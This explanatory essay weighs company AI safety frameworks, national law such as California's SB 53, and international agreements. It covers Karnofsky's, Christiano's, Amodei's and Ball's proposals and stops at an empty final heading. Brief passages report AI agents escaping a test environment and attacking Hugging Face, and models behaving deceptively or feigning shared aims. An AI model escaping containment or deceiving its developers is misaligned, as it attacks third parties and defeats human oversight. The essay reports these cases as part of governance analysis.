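# AI company self-governance, national regulation and international agreements: complements or substitutes?

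## Three levels of control and what complement and substitute mean

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers, governments and the developers themselves worry that these models could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and that operators could lose control of them. Three levels of control are meant to prevent this. Self-governance means rules that AI companies set for themselves, alone or jointly, without being legally required to. National regulation is binding law within one jurisdiction, which here includes US states and the European Union. International agreements are arrangements between countries, and the legally binding ones are treaties.

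Some proposals combine all three levels of control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a plan in which companies admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry govern the pace of development together, and the United States coordinates with China on safety. Such measures may help or hinder one another. A public promise from companies can give legislators a text to copy, or a reason to think that no law is needed. A strict law in one country can show other countries what is workable, or drive the risky work to them.

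### A framework, a statute and an understanding between presidents

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its strongest models and for the safeguards that each level of danger requires. Its core is a list of capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. If a model reaches a threshold, or if the company cannot rule out that it does, the company must put certain safeguards in place before continuing work. The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky named this structure an if-then commitment. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares the early frameworks to a software company's first rough release, which users try out and the company keeps revising. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies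 had published a framework by December 2025.

Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, the company promises to filter out dangerous requests, control who may bypass the filters, and secure the model against theft. Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic introduced these protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

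Some frameworks also include a conditional pause, a commitment to stop training or release if a model reaches a stated danger level before the stated safeguards are ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under Anthropic's original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next capability level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made a similar pledge "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. A person who led the drafting of Anthropic's current policy wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that readers had easily taken the older one for "binding ourselves to the mast".

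The current version is looser. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the general pause with a narrower promise to delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that relays the technology site Gizmodo, says that Anthropic treated this threshold as reached in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026. If that second-hand account is right, the delay would depend, under the July text, on how close the competitors are. Anthropic (2026) adds, in its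 log of changes to the policy, that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Every company has that freedom, but in a conditional pause the company says in advance when it will use it.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a statute in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it, but leaves each company to write its own. Developers must also report an incident to the state within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is one million dollars.

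Agreements between states on AI are less developed. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found only one substantive AI agreement between Washington and Beijing, an understanding between presidents Biden and Xi that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have since begun to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, though neither the hotline nor the nuclear understanding is a treaty.

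| | Who writes the rule | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework (Anthropic's RSP) | The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes; the board approves them | Anthropic | Its own staff, and outside reviewers whom it selects | Trust and reputation |
| Statute (SB 53) | The California legislature; each company fills in its own framework | Large frontier developers | The state | A civil penalty of up to $1 million |
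| Agreement between states (Biden–Xi understanding) | The two presidents | The two governments | No inspectorate | Diplomatic standing |

The last two columns matter most for whether a rule holds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes three conditions for accountability from political theory: outsiders can observe what the governed party does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Anthropic's policy goes some way towards the first two. The company publishes risk reports, shows unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and commissions an outside review about once a year, although the review covers procedure and not whether the safety decisions were good. The policy does not meet the third condition, because it gives nobody outside the company the power to order it to do anything.

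Breaking a commitment can still do harm through the loss of trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that by going back on its earlier commitments Anthropic had made future coordination harder among companies and between companies and governments. The usual international model for a rule with inspectors is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites under treaty. Rost can include it in a comparison of AI governance only as an analogy.

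### Why careful companies may not stay careful

Suppose two developers are about equally strong. Each would rather they both spend an extra three months on safety tests than that neither does, because a disaster caused by either would hurt both. But a developer that waits alone pays for the delay, loses customers and staff to the other, and hardly makes the world safer, since the other still releases its model without the extra tests. Both therefore skip the tests, even though each would have preferred that both do them. This is a collective-action problem. It can arise without anyone having bad intentions, as long as being careful puts a developer at a disadvantage, the danger depends on what everyone does, and no party can hold another to a deal.

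Anthropic gives this as its reason for loosening its policy. If one developer paused while others pressed on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened. Its narrower promise fits this reasoning, because a company with a clear lead can wait without being overtaken. Another difficulty is that one careless developer may be enough to cause the harm. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report, says that Amodei is asking for compulsory rules because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, however well the rest behave.

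Outsiders cannot easily tell a company caught in this problem from one that simply prefers to race. Mint's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI* quotes Anthropic saying in June 2026 that slowing the technology down, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing". It also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thinks the company does not want a pause, at least for now, and gives up nothing by saying so. Both readings fit a company that calls for restraint and keeps building. The way to distinguish them would be to see how the company acts when somebody offers a deal that binds everyone, itself included.

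A national law can bind every developer within a country's borders but leave governments facing the same problem as the two companies. If one government regulates strictly, risky activity may move to places its rules do not reach, or grow there. Economists call this leakage. In its policy, Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. An agreement between governments could address this problem, but each would want to know that the other is keeping it, so such agreements depend on verification, the means by which one party checks another.

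### Does it work better, and does it become more likely?

People often conflate two questions when they use the words "complement" and "substitute" in this debate. One is functional, namely whether two measures used together duplicate each other's effects or strengthen them. If V is the harm that a measure prevents, promises and law are functional complements when V(both) is greater than V(promises) + V(law), and functional substitutes when it is smaller. A law requiring tests that every company already runs properly would prevent little additional harm, so the law and the promises would be close substitutes.

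Complements in this sense are easy to find in AI. Amodei wants companies to agree among themselves to limit the pace of development, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". A change in law would let companies make promises that they could not safely make without it. Self-governance can also support the law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it supplies detail that the EU's AI Act lacks, and developers may use it to show that they meet the Act's binding duties.

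Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document and keeps its RSP for the measures it considers most central. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will write one text for the law and another "for real". If they do, the legal duty to follow a published framework may never apply to their more ambitious promises.

The other question is political: does adopting one measure change the chance of getting the other? For promises and law, it compares P(law | promises), the probability that a legislature passes a law given that companies have made promises, with P(law | no promises). If the first number is higher, promises and law are political complements. If it is lower, the promises crowd out the law, whether or not they do its work. When companies act voluntarily so that stricter law will not pass, the term is forestalling.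 (Federal preemption is something else: US federal law overriding state law on the same matter.)

The political comparison is hard to make from the historical record because nobody can observe the same legislature at the same moment with and without the promises. A public scare may produce both promises and laws, which would make the promises look more helpful than they were. Knowing which came first does not help much either. Singer notes that a Chinese industry pledge and related recommendations of 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but the government might have regulated anyway. The comparison also has to distinguish mild laws from strict ones, since promises could make a mild law more likely and a strict one less likely.

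Two measures can be complements functionally but substitutes politically. For example, a sprinkler maker might publish its own standard for pipe sizes, water pressure and yearly tests while the town council considers a fire code requiring sprinklers in every large building. These are functional complements because the code would extend sprinklers to buildings whose owners would not choose to buy them, and the standard would give inspectors a settled way to judge whether a system is any good, which they would otherwise lack. But the standard may become a political substitute for the code if it persuades councillors that the trade is already dealing with the problem and they drop the code.

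Some invented numbers make it possible to weigh the one effect against the other. Say that over ten years the standard alone would prevent 10 serious fires, the code alone 30, and both together 60. Say also that the chance of a code is 50 percent without the standard and falls to 30 percent with it. The standard is worth having, on average, if

P(code | standard) × V(both) + P(no code | standard) × V(standard) > P(code | no standard) × V(code).

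The left side is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 fires prevented, and the right side is 0.5 × 30 = 15. The standard crowds out the code, but the town is still safer with the standard than without it. If the standard were weaker, preventing 2 fires alone and 40 together with the code, the two would still be functional complements, because 40 is more than 2 + 30. But the left side would fall to 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 2 = 13.4, which is less than 15, so the town would be better off without the standard. Therefore, neither evidence that promises crowd out law nor evidence that the two work well together would settle whether companies should make promises. The answer also depends on how much the promises achieve if no law ever comes.

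The reverse mixture is also possible. A law that adds little to what companies already do may pass easily, because complying with it costs them almost nothing.

### The three pairs

Of the possible pairs, company promises and law have the longest record in AI. When seven companies made commitments to the White House in 2023, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether these would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation", which is the political question. They also raised the functional question, doubting how much force the commitments would have without legislation behind them.

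For national law and treaties, the functional questions are how much a national law can achieve while developers in other countries remain unrestricted, and whether a treaty could work at all without national laws to implement it. Politically, a government with strict domestic rules may press other governments to match them, or it may find that it has already made the concessions it could have traded for theirs.

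The relationship between company promises and treaties gets less attention, though companies can sometimes act where governments are stuck. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resemble the Seoul pledges. Singer says that such commitments are no replacement for regulation, and describes what companies in both countries could build as "temporary scaffolding" until governments create something permanent. Such arrangements might make a treaty easier to write, because companies on both sides would already use similar tests and terms. They might also stay in place for years and leave governments feeling less need for permanent rules.

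## The case for company standards first, then law, then international agreement

On one view, company promises, laws and treaties are successive stages. Companies first commit to tests, safeguards and, if necessary, a pause. Legislators then make those commitments compulsory and stricter, and governments eventually extend them across borders. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), defended company policies on these grounds in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its RSP. Both had been working to get developers to adopt such policies, and neither thought the policies would be enough.

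### Two statements from October 2023

Karnofsky's first choice was much more drastic. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, on making AI generally more capable and on building more of the chips most useful for large training runs. The pause would end only when it was clear how to go a step further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and he thought that a series of pauses and small steps might last for decades. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built transformative systems soon, using roughly the same approach as they were then.

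He hesitated to campaign for a pause because he feared a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve chips and algorithms, so that progress would leap ahead once the ban ended. Loosely enforced rules might hold back only the people who worried most about the risks. He thought a US law against training runs larger than those behind the best models of the time would probably do good if the public broadly supported it, even before other countries followed, because it would show them how seriously the United States took the threat. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next administration would probably overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

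Company policies were his compromise with people who saw the risks differently. He disclosed at the start of the post that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile 2026 article in The American Conservative, adds that he now works at Anthropic and that his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of its chief executive. These ties do not refute his argument, but they are a reason to want evidence where he relies on his own judgement, especially about how governments will react.

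In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) argued that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, because some companies would probably not adopt them, oversight would be too weak, and the public should demand more safety than developers are likely to volunteer. But he believed the policies made effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made it harder. His support therefore depends on voluntary policies and law being political complements.

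Christiano also estimated that a very good policy, properly carried out, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A reader objected that a few years' delay might not be enough to solve the technical problem, and guessed that even a strong treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60 to about 50 percent. Christiano replied that good policies would require a much longer pause if the problem turned out to be extremely hard, and that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". His tenfold estimate therefore covers all three stages together, not company policies alone. Christiano was more worried about whether anyone would carry out such policies.

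### How company policies could lead to law

People who disagree about AI risk can still agree on a conditional pause. Karnofsky had in mind people who find catastrophic risks far-fetched, expect safety research to keep up, or care more about keeping the United States ahead. Few of them would support an immediate pause. He explained the reasoning further in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Someone who thinks AI will never be able to guide a novice through making a weapon gives up little by promising to act if it can, because they expect only to have to run the tests, while someone who expects AI to have that ability next year expects the promise to bring safeguards then. Once both accept that some findings would justify a pause, they can argue later about which ones. Karnofsky thought this wider consensus would make it easier to get well-designed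 and well-enforced law.

Company policies can also serve as a first draft for regulators. Karnofsky expected good AI regulation to be very hard to design, so his instinct was to hope that somebody would make an attempt, learn from its faults and try again. Christiano added that officials can learn from the policies what companies already do, which can help them write or justify a rule. If an opponent says that mandatory testing is unworkable, a legislator can point to a company that does it. A statute can also copy the form of company documents, as SB 53 did with published frameworks. The draft will probably be too lenient, since companies write it for themselves, and both men expected the law to go further.

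The third benefit is practical experience. A rule that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities and secure their data centres is of little use if nobody knows how to run the tests or how much security is enough. Companies that commit to these measures before the law requires them have to find out, and regulators can then adopt methods that have worked in some practical use.

A published policy also gives outsiders a standard they can hold a company to. Christiano contrasted such a policy with a vague promise to improve safety at some point, and used Anthropic's to assess the company. He praised Anthropic for naming the test results that would trigger stronger safeguards. He also listed weaknesses: the tests were rough, nobody had yet worked out suitable security audits, and Anthropic's own board approved any changes. Such criticism can push a company to do better or give policymakers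 reasons to set stricter requirements.

But a company that publishes a detailed policy exposes itself to more criticism than one that publishes nothing. A commenter who had helped draft the testing method in Anthropic's policy worried that this would teach companies to say as little as possible, and proposed that critics of one company's policy always name the companies that have none. A company can also lower its own standard, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it withdrew its general commitment to pause.

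### One commitment in detail

Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment contains the most developed version of the idea. His worked example applies if an AI model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

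The difficulty is telling when a model has reached the "if". The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that worked without the model. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky describes cheaper approximations:

- Novices attempt laboratory tasks that are as difficult as the real ones but involve a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between people.
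- A human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a chat program. Researchers learn which steps people need help with, and can turn the conversations into automated tests.
- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology. This was the most common kind of test in 2024.

Answering the test questions is easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe in this respect, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by starting the safeguards when the tests show that the ability is near. Testers also have to try hard to bring out a model's abilities, because a model that seems harmless may do much better with different prompts or extra training. A regulator without experience of such testing would have to guess how wide the buffer should be and how hard testers should try.

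In 2024, companies answered some of these questions in different ways. OpenAI's policy was not to release a model that it still rated as high-risk after adding safeguards, and not to continue developing one that it rated as critical. Google DeepMind decided case by case which safeguards to apply at each threshold.

An advantage of this format is that the same commitment can move from company policy to law to treaty, with only the enforcer changing. A company can adopt it alone, or several can act together. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test for dangerous abilities and coordinate their pauses. A regulator can enforce the same conditions by law. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* includes them in a proposed treaty, arguing that once the most powerful nations have signed, each will want to verify that the others comply. But they may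 not be able to, and a company's policy doesn't test whether one government can inspect another's data centres.

If-then commitments appeal widely partly because people who expect different futures can all sign them, but when the evidence arrives, some signatories will have a reason to dispute it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have since done such things or come close, and that companies have not paused. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because no company made that promise in 2020, and a written promise would have been harder to ignore.

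### What if political support is moderate?

Karnofsky acknowledged in *We're Not Ready* that governments might see company policies as sufficient and either pass no law or simply write those policies into law. He considered the risk low. He argued that if there is strong political support for going well beyond what companies want, legislators will treat the industry's rules as a minimum. Without that support, a strict law would not pass anyway, and industry standards with conditional pauses would be better than nothing.

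He leaves out the case in between, in which a strict law has enough support to pass but modest steps would satisfy some of its supporters. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100. Thirty members want a strict law whatever the companies do, and thirty oppose any law. The other forty want somebody to deal with the danger and do not much mind who. If the companies have done nothing, all forty vote for the strict bill, which passes with 70 votes. If the companies have published policies, 25 of the forty may decide that the problem is under control, or may prefer a mild bill that copies the policies. If so, the strict bill gets 45 votes and fails. The industry's rules have then replaced a stricter law instead of becoming a minimum for it.

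The middle case could turn out differently. The forty might refuse to vote for any bill until somebody has shown that the tests work, in which case the same policies would supply the majority. Karnofsky's two cases do not show which reaction is more common.

As a safeguard, he did suggest that people who promote company policies should say openly, as he did, that the policies are not enough. This would help to the extent that the undecided members hear the warning and give it more weight than the reassurance that the companies have acted. He also thought it wrong to oppose an improvement because others might mistake it for a solution. That is a fair reply to people who would rather have no company policies at all, but it is less persuasive against those who accept the policies and want companies to press for binding law at the same time.

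Christiano acknowledged that he offered little evidence on this point. He wrote that he was not a policy expert but had the impression that people who knew more about policy broadly agreed with him. He had mostly seen company policies discussed where the likely alternative was less action, which is Karnofsky's case of weak support. A commenter on Karnofsky's post disputed that support was weak, citing recent surveys suggesting considerable public backing for a strongly enforced global pause.

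### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 about 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories named in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* include OpenAI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and Dario Amodei.

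The letter's signatories form a larger version of Karnofsky's coalition. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the letter's breadth to careful wording that let people sign if they wanted the means to slow down later, even if they saw no case yet for using them. One signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The coalition is broad partly because its members agreed on so little. Unlike a conditional pause, the letter does not name any findings that would stop work.

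The signatories also addressed the government first, whereas Karnofsky and Christiano had started with the companies. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the developer Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved, which is closer to the 2023 sequence. In a statement quoted in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work alongside other companies.

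In September, Amodei published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped and hundreds of them joined the attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

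His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
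3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter for the later steps because a company that agrees to slow down will want to know that its competitors are slowing down too.

Amodei wrote that the steps need not come in strict order. The Indian Express quotes him saying that companies should set standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", because passing laws takes time. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he calls regulation of all US frontier developers the "most effective method of pacing", since it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. The government has to act first if competitors are to agree to slow development. Holland & Knight explain that a US court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, and that a safety motive would be unlikely to save it if the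 court saw no other purpose in the deal. In a footnote, Amodei mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers. Companies can admit evaluators without such help, because each can do so alone.

Amodei and Karnofsky also disagree about what an earlier pause would have achieved. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Karnofsky wrote that year that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models. If he was right, a pause would have given researchers time for safety work that they missed during the years spent building up from company policies.

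In November, the second part of Amodei's essay set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Amodei says voluntary measures spread because companies compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz calls this a "cool dynamic" but objects that by staying at the front to set an example, Anthropic also draws others into a faster race to build superintelligence.

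One proposed rule would make developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants the law to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays from Reuters. That is less than a quarter of Amodei's proposed minimum, which supports Christiano's expectation that companies will volunteer less than the public should demand. Regulators may still learn from the trial how such a rule works in practice. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which makes them easier to try but gives outsiders less basis for holding the company to them.

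Some legislators already want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable. His principles would let regulators block dangerous models, which is far more than most company policies offered in 2023. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Undecided members of Congress could treat his proposal as a step towards Casar's bill or as a reason to vote against it.

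## The case for company standards in place of new law or a treaty

Karnofsky and Christiano defended company policies as a step toward law. Other writers think that privately written standards can provide most of the governance AI needs, at least while the technology is changing fast, and that a conventional regulator or a treaty would work less well. These writers differ on how much outside pressure companies need. Under self-policing, each company sets its own rules and checks that it follows them. Under licensed private governance, companies choose among private regulators that the government authorises and inspects. Regulation by insurance relies on insurers to make developers careful, since insurers would have to pay for a disaster.

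### Why leave the rules to developers?

The people who build frontier models know more about them than anyone else. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks for which only a developer can take the main responsibility, such as checking training data for security flaws and watching for illicit requests. Officials writing rules for this work must learn most of the facts from the companies. But the company that understands a risk best may also gain most from playing it down. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* argues that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, but that because outsiders know so little, management should not be the only judge of whether its controls work.

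Ball gives an example of rules that aged quickly. Several laws and bills, including the EU's AI Act, apply to models above a threshold, often set by the computing power used in training. Developers then found that they could greatly improve a trained model by using further rounds of trial and error to teach it to reason. According to Ball, many thresholds would have missed the resulting models, though these were plainly at the frontier. A company can rewrite its own standard as soon as it notices such a gap, while a legislature may need years. However, Ball's remedy is to regulate the company instead of the individual model, which legislators can also do by statute. The ability to rewrite a standard quickly also makes it easy to loosen, as Anthropic showed in February 2026.

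Ball's main political objection is to a central AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lose work to AI, and a regulator with general power over frontier models would give them a single place to lobby for restrictions. This worries him more than the usual concern that regulated companies will bend the rules in their own favour. He cites a Nevada bill that would require licensed professionals to review AI output that competes with their work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also doubts that a legislature would pay for a good regulator. The US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties, but it lacks money and uses outdated computer systems.

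Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. By September 2026, critics were accusing frontier developers of doing so. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the developers, argues that safety teams, audits and board committees cost little to companies that already have them and a lot to smaller rivals. But the standards it criticizes are voluntary ones that Congress might later copy. Large companies can therefore gain an advantage from rules they write themselves as well as those they lobby for.

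Ball wrote in April 2025 that there was "currently no path" to global governance of advanced AI. He argued that the United States and China were rivals on too many other matters, and he could not see how anyone would enforce limits on each country's use of AI without worldwide surveillance. He did not oppose diplomacy, and he expected brief opportunities for it. He argued that the United States would be better prepared to take them if it already had working institutions at home that other countries could adopt. He thought private bodies would suit this best because they operate across borders more easily than governments. If he is right, private standards would make an agreement more likely, though he offered no case in which this has happened.

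### What liability law already does

A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone or damages their property, and the victim can sue for compensation without any new statute. Ball calls tort liability America's current default for governing frontier AI. It appeals to people who oppose new rules because courts respond to harm that has happened, while legislators may write laws against harm that never comes. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Ball thinks that if a model escaped from a developer's test environment and began defrauding people, the developer could and probably should be liable. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

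Ball is much more critical of liability when a customer misuses a model to harm somebody else. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used, and he argues that AI will be just as basic a technology. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Since people use intelligence for everything they do, he doubts that any misuse would be clearly unforeseeable. Judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved, which is often the developer, whether or not it was most to blame.

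The tort system is also slow and expensive. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they give other companies little guidance. Ball estimates that victims receive about half of the compensation, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. These are arguments against relying on courts for everyday misuse. In a catastrophe, a lawsuit also comes after the damage, and the company may not have enough money to pay for it.

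### Private regulators with a government licence

Ball proposes that developers accept outside oversight in return for protection from some of these lawsuits. California's SB 813 was a bill along similar lines. His scheme would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts, which licenses private regulators. Applicants must show that they are technically competent and independent of the industry.
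2. Each private regulator publishes standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may choose one of these regulators or stay out altogether. If it meets the standards, the regulator certifies it and then audits it once a year.
4. Certification brings a safe harbour, which means that people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model cannot sue the developer in tort.
5. The regulator can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the standards. The protection also fails if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
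6. The commission audits the regulators too, and can revoke the licence of one that ignored breaches.

Ball wants several regulators to compete, so that they keep their costs down and try out different methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers. The danger is that developers will all choose the most lenient regulator, and Ball proposes a shared penalty to deter this. Suppose companies A and B pick the same lax regulator and B's model contributes to a major disaster. When the commission revokes the regulator's licence, A loses its protection along with B, so A has a reason to avoid lax regulators. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. It might also be difficult to use, because if most of the industry had chosen one regulator, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence and expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

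Staffing is another difficulty, because many of the qualified people will have worked for frontier developers and may still own shares in them. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, or capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

Under the safe harbour, a developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, including an escape during testing, and laws on civil rights and consumer protection would not change. Legislators could also restrict full protection to incidents below a certain size, for example those causing less than $500 million of damage. Without a limit, the developer would be safe from tort claims even after the worst kinds of misuse, unless its own conduct had been grossly negligent or worse.

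Ball's proposal requires a statute because private bodies, although they can already publish standards and certify companies, cannot stop an injured third party from suing. It is therefore an alternative to a central regulator and a complement to law in the functional sense. Developers would have much less reason to seek certification without the safe harbour, and the commission would have nobody to license if no private regulators came forward. Ball would prefer a federal statute, so that developers do not face different liability rules in different states.

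Because joining is voluntary, the scheme will be weakest against developers that have little to lose in court. A company with few assets gains little from protection against large claims and can save the cost of audits by staying out. Such a company might be the careless kind that Amodei wants the law to cover.

### Discipline through insurance

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if the harm it causes could exceed its assets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and that $300 million of safety work would halve that chance. The work would prevent $500 million of expected damage (0.5% × $100 billion), so it is worth doing. But the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so its own expected saving is only $50 million (0.5% × $10 billion),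 and it skips the work. An insurer that had to pay the full $100 billion would have an expected saving of $500 million, so it could require the safety work or offer a discount large enough to cover it.

Insurance can also make companies less careful because somebody else will pay if things go wrong, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this problem. An insurer can make the company bear part of each loss, monitor its behaviour, pay for safety research, or refuse to cover it until it improves. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and spread good practice, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions.

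Trout finds considerable potential for insurance in frontier AI, especially for catastrophic risks, but does not expect the market to realise it unaided. One reason is that the hypothetical developer would pay more with insurance than it expects to lose without it. Uninsured, it has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. With full cover, it would pay a fair premium of $500 million plus $300 million for safety work, so it will not buy the policy unless it has to.

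Trout therefore recommends a law that requires the major developers to insure against catastrophes. He would have one specialised insurer cover them all, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then share the losses that the others caused, so it would have a financial reason to care about their safety. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though he states that it did not fund the research.

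Like licensing, this version needs a statute, and a more demanding one, since developers could not opt out. An insurer would also have to price disasters that have not yet happened. But it might support regulation. Trout notes that insurers sometimes lobby for stricter rules on the activities they cover, and one that stood to lose $100 billion would have good reason to. He also argues against the view that an insurance scheme would crowd out rules meant to prevent harm.

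### The White House Accord of September 2026

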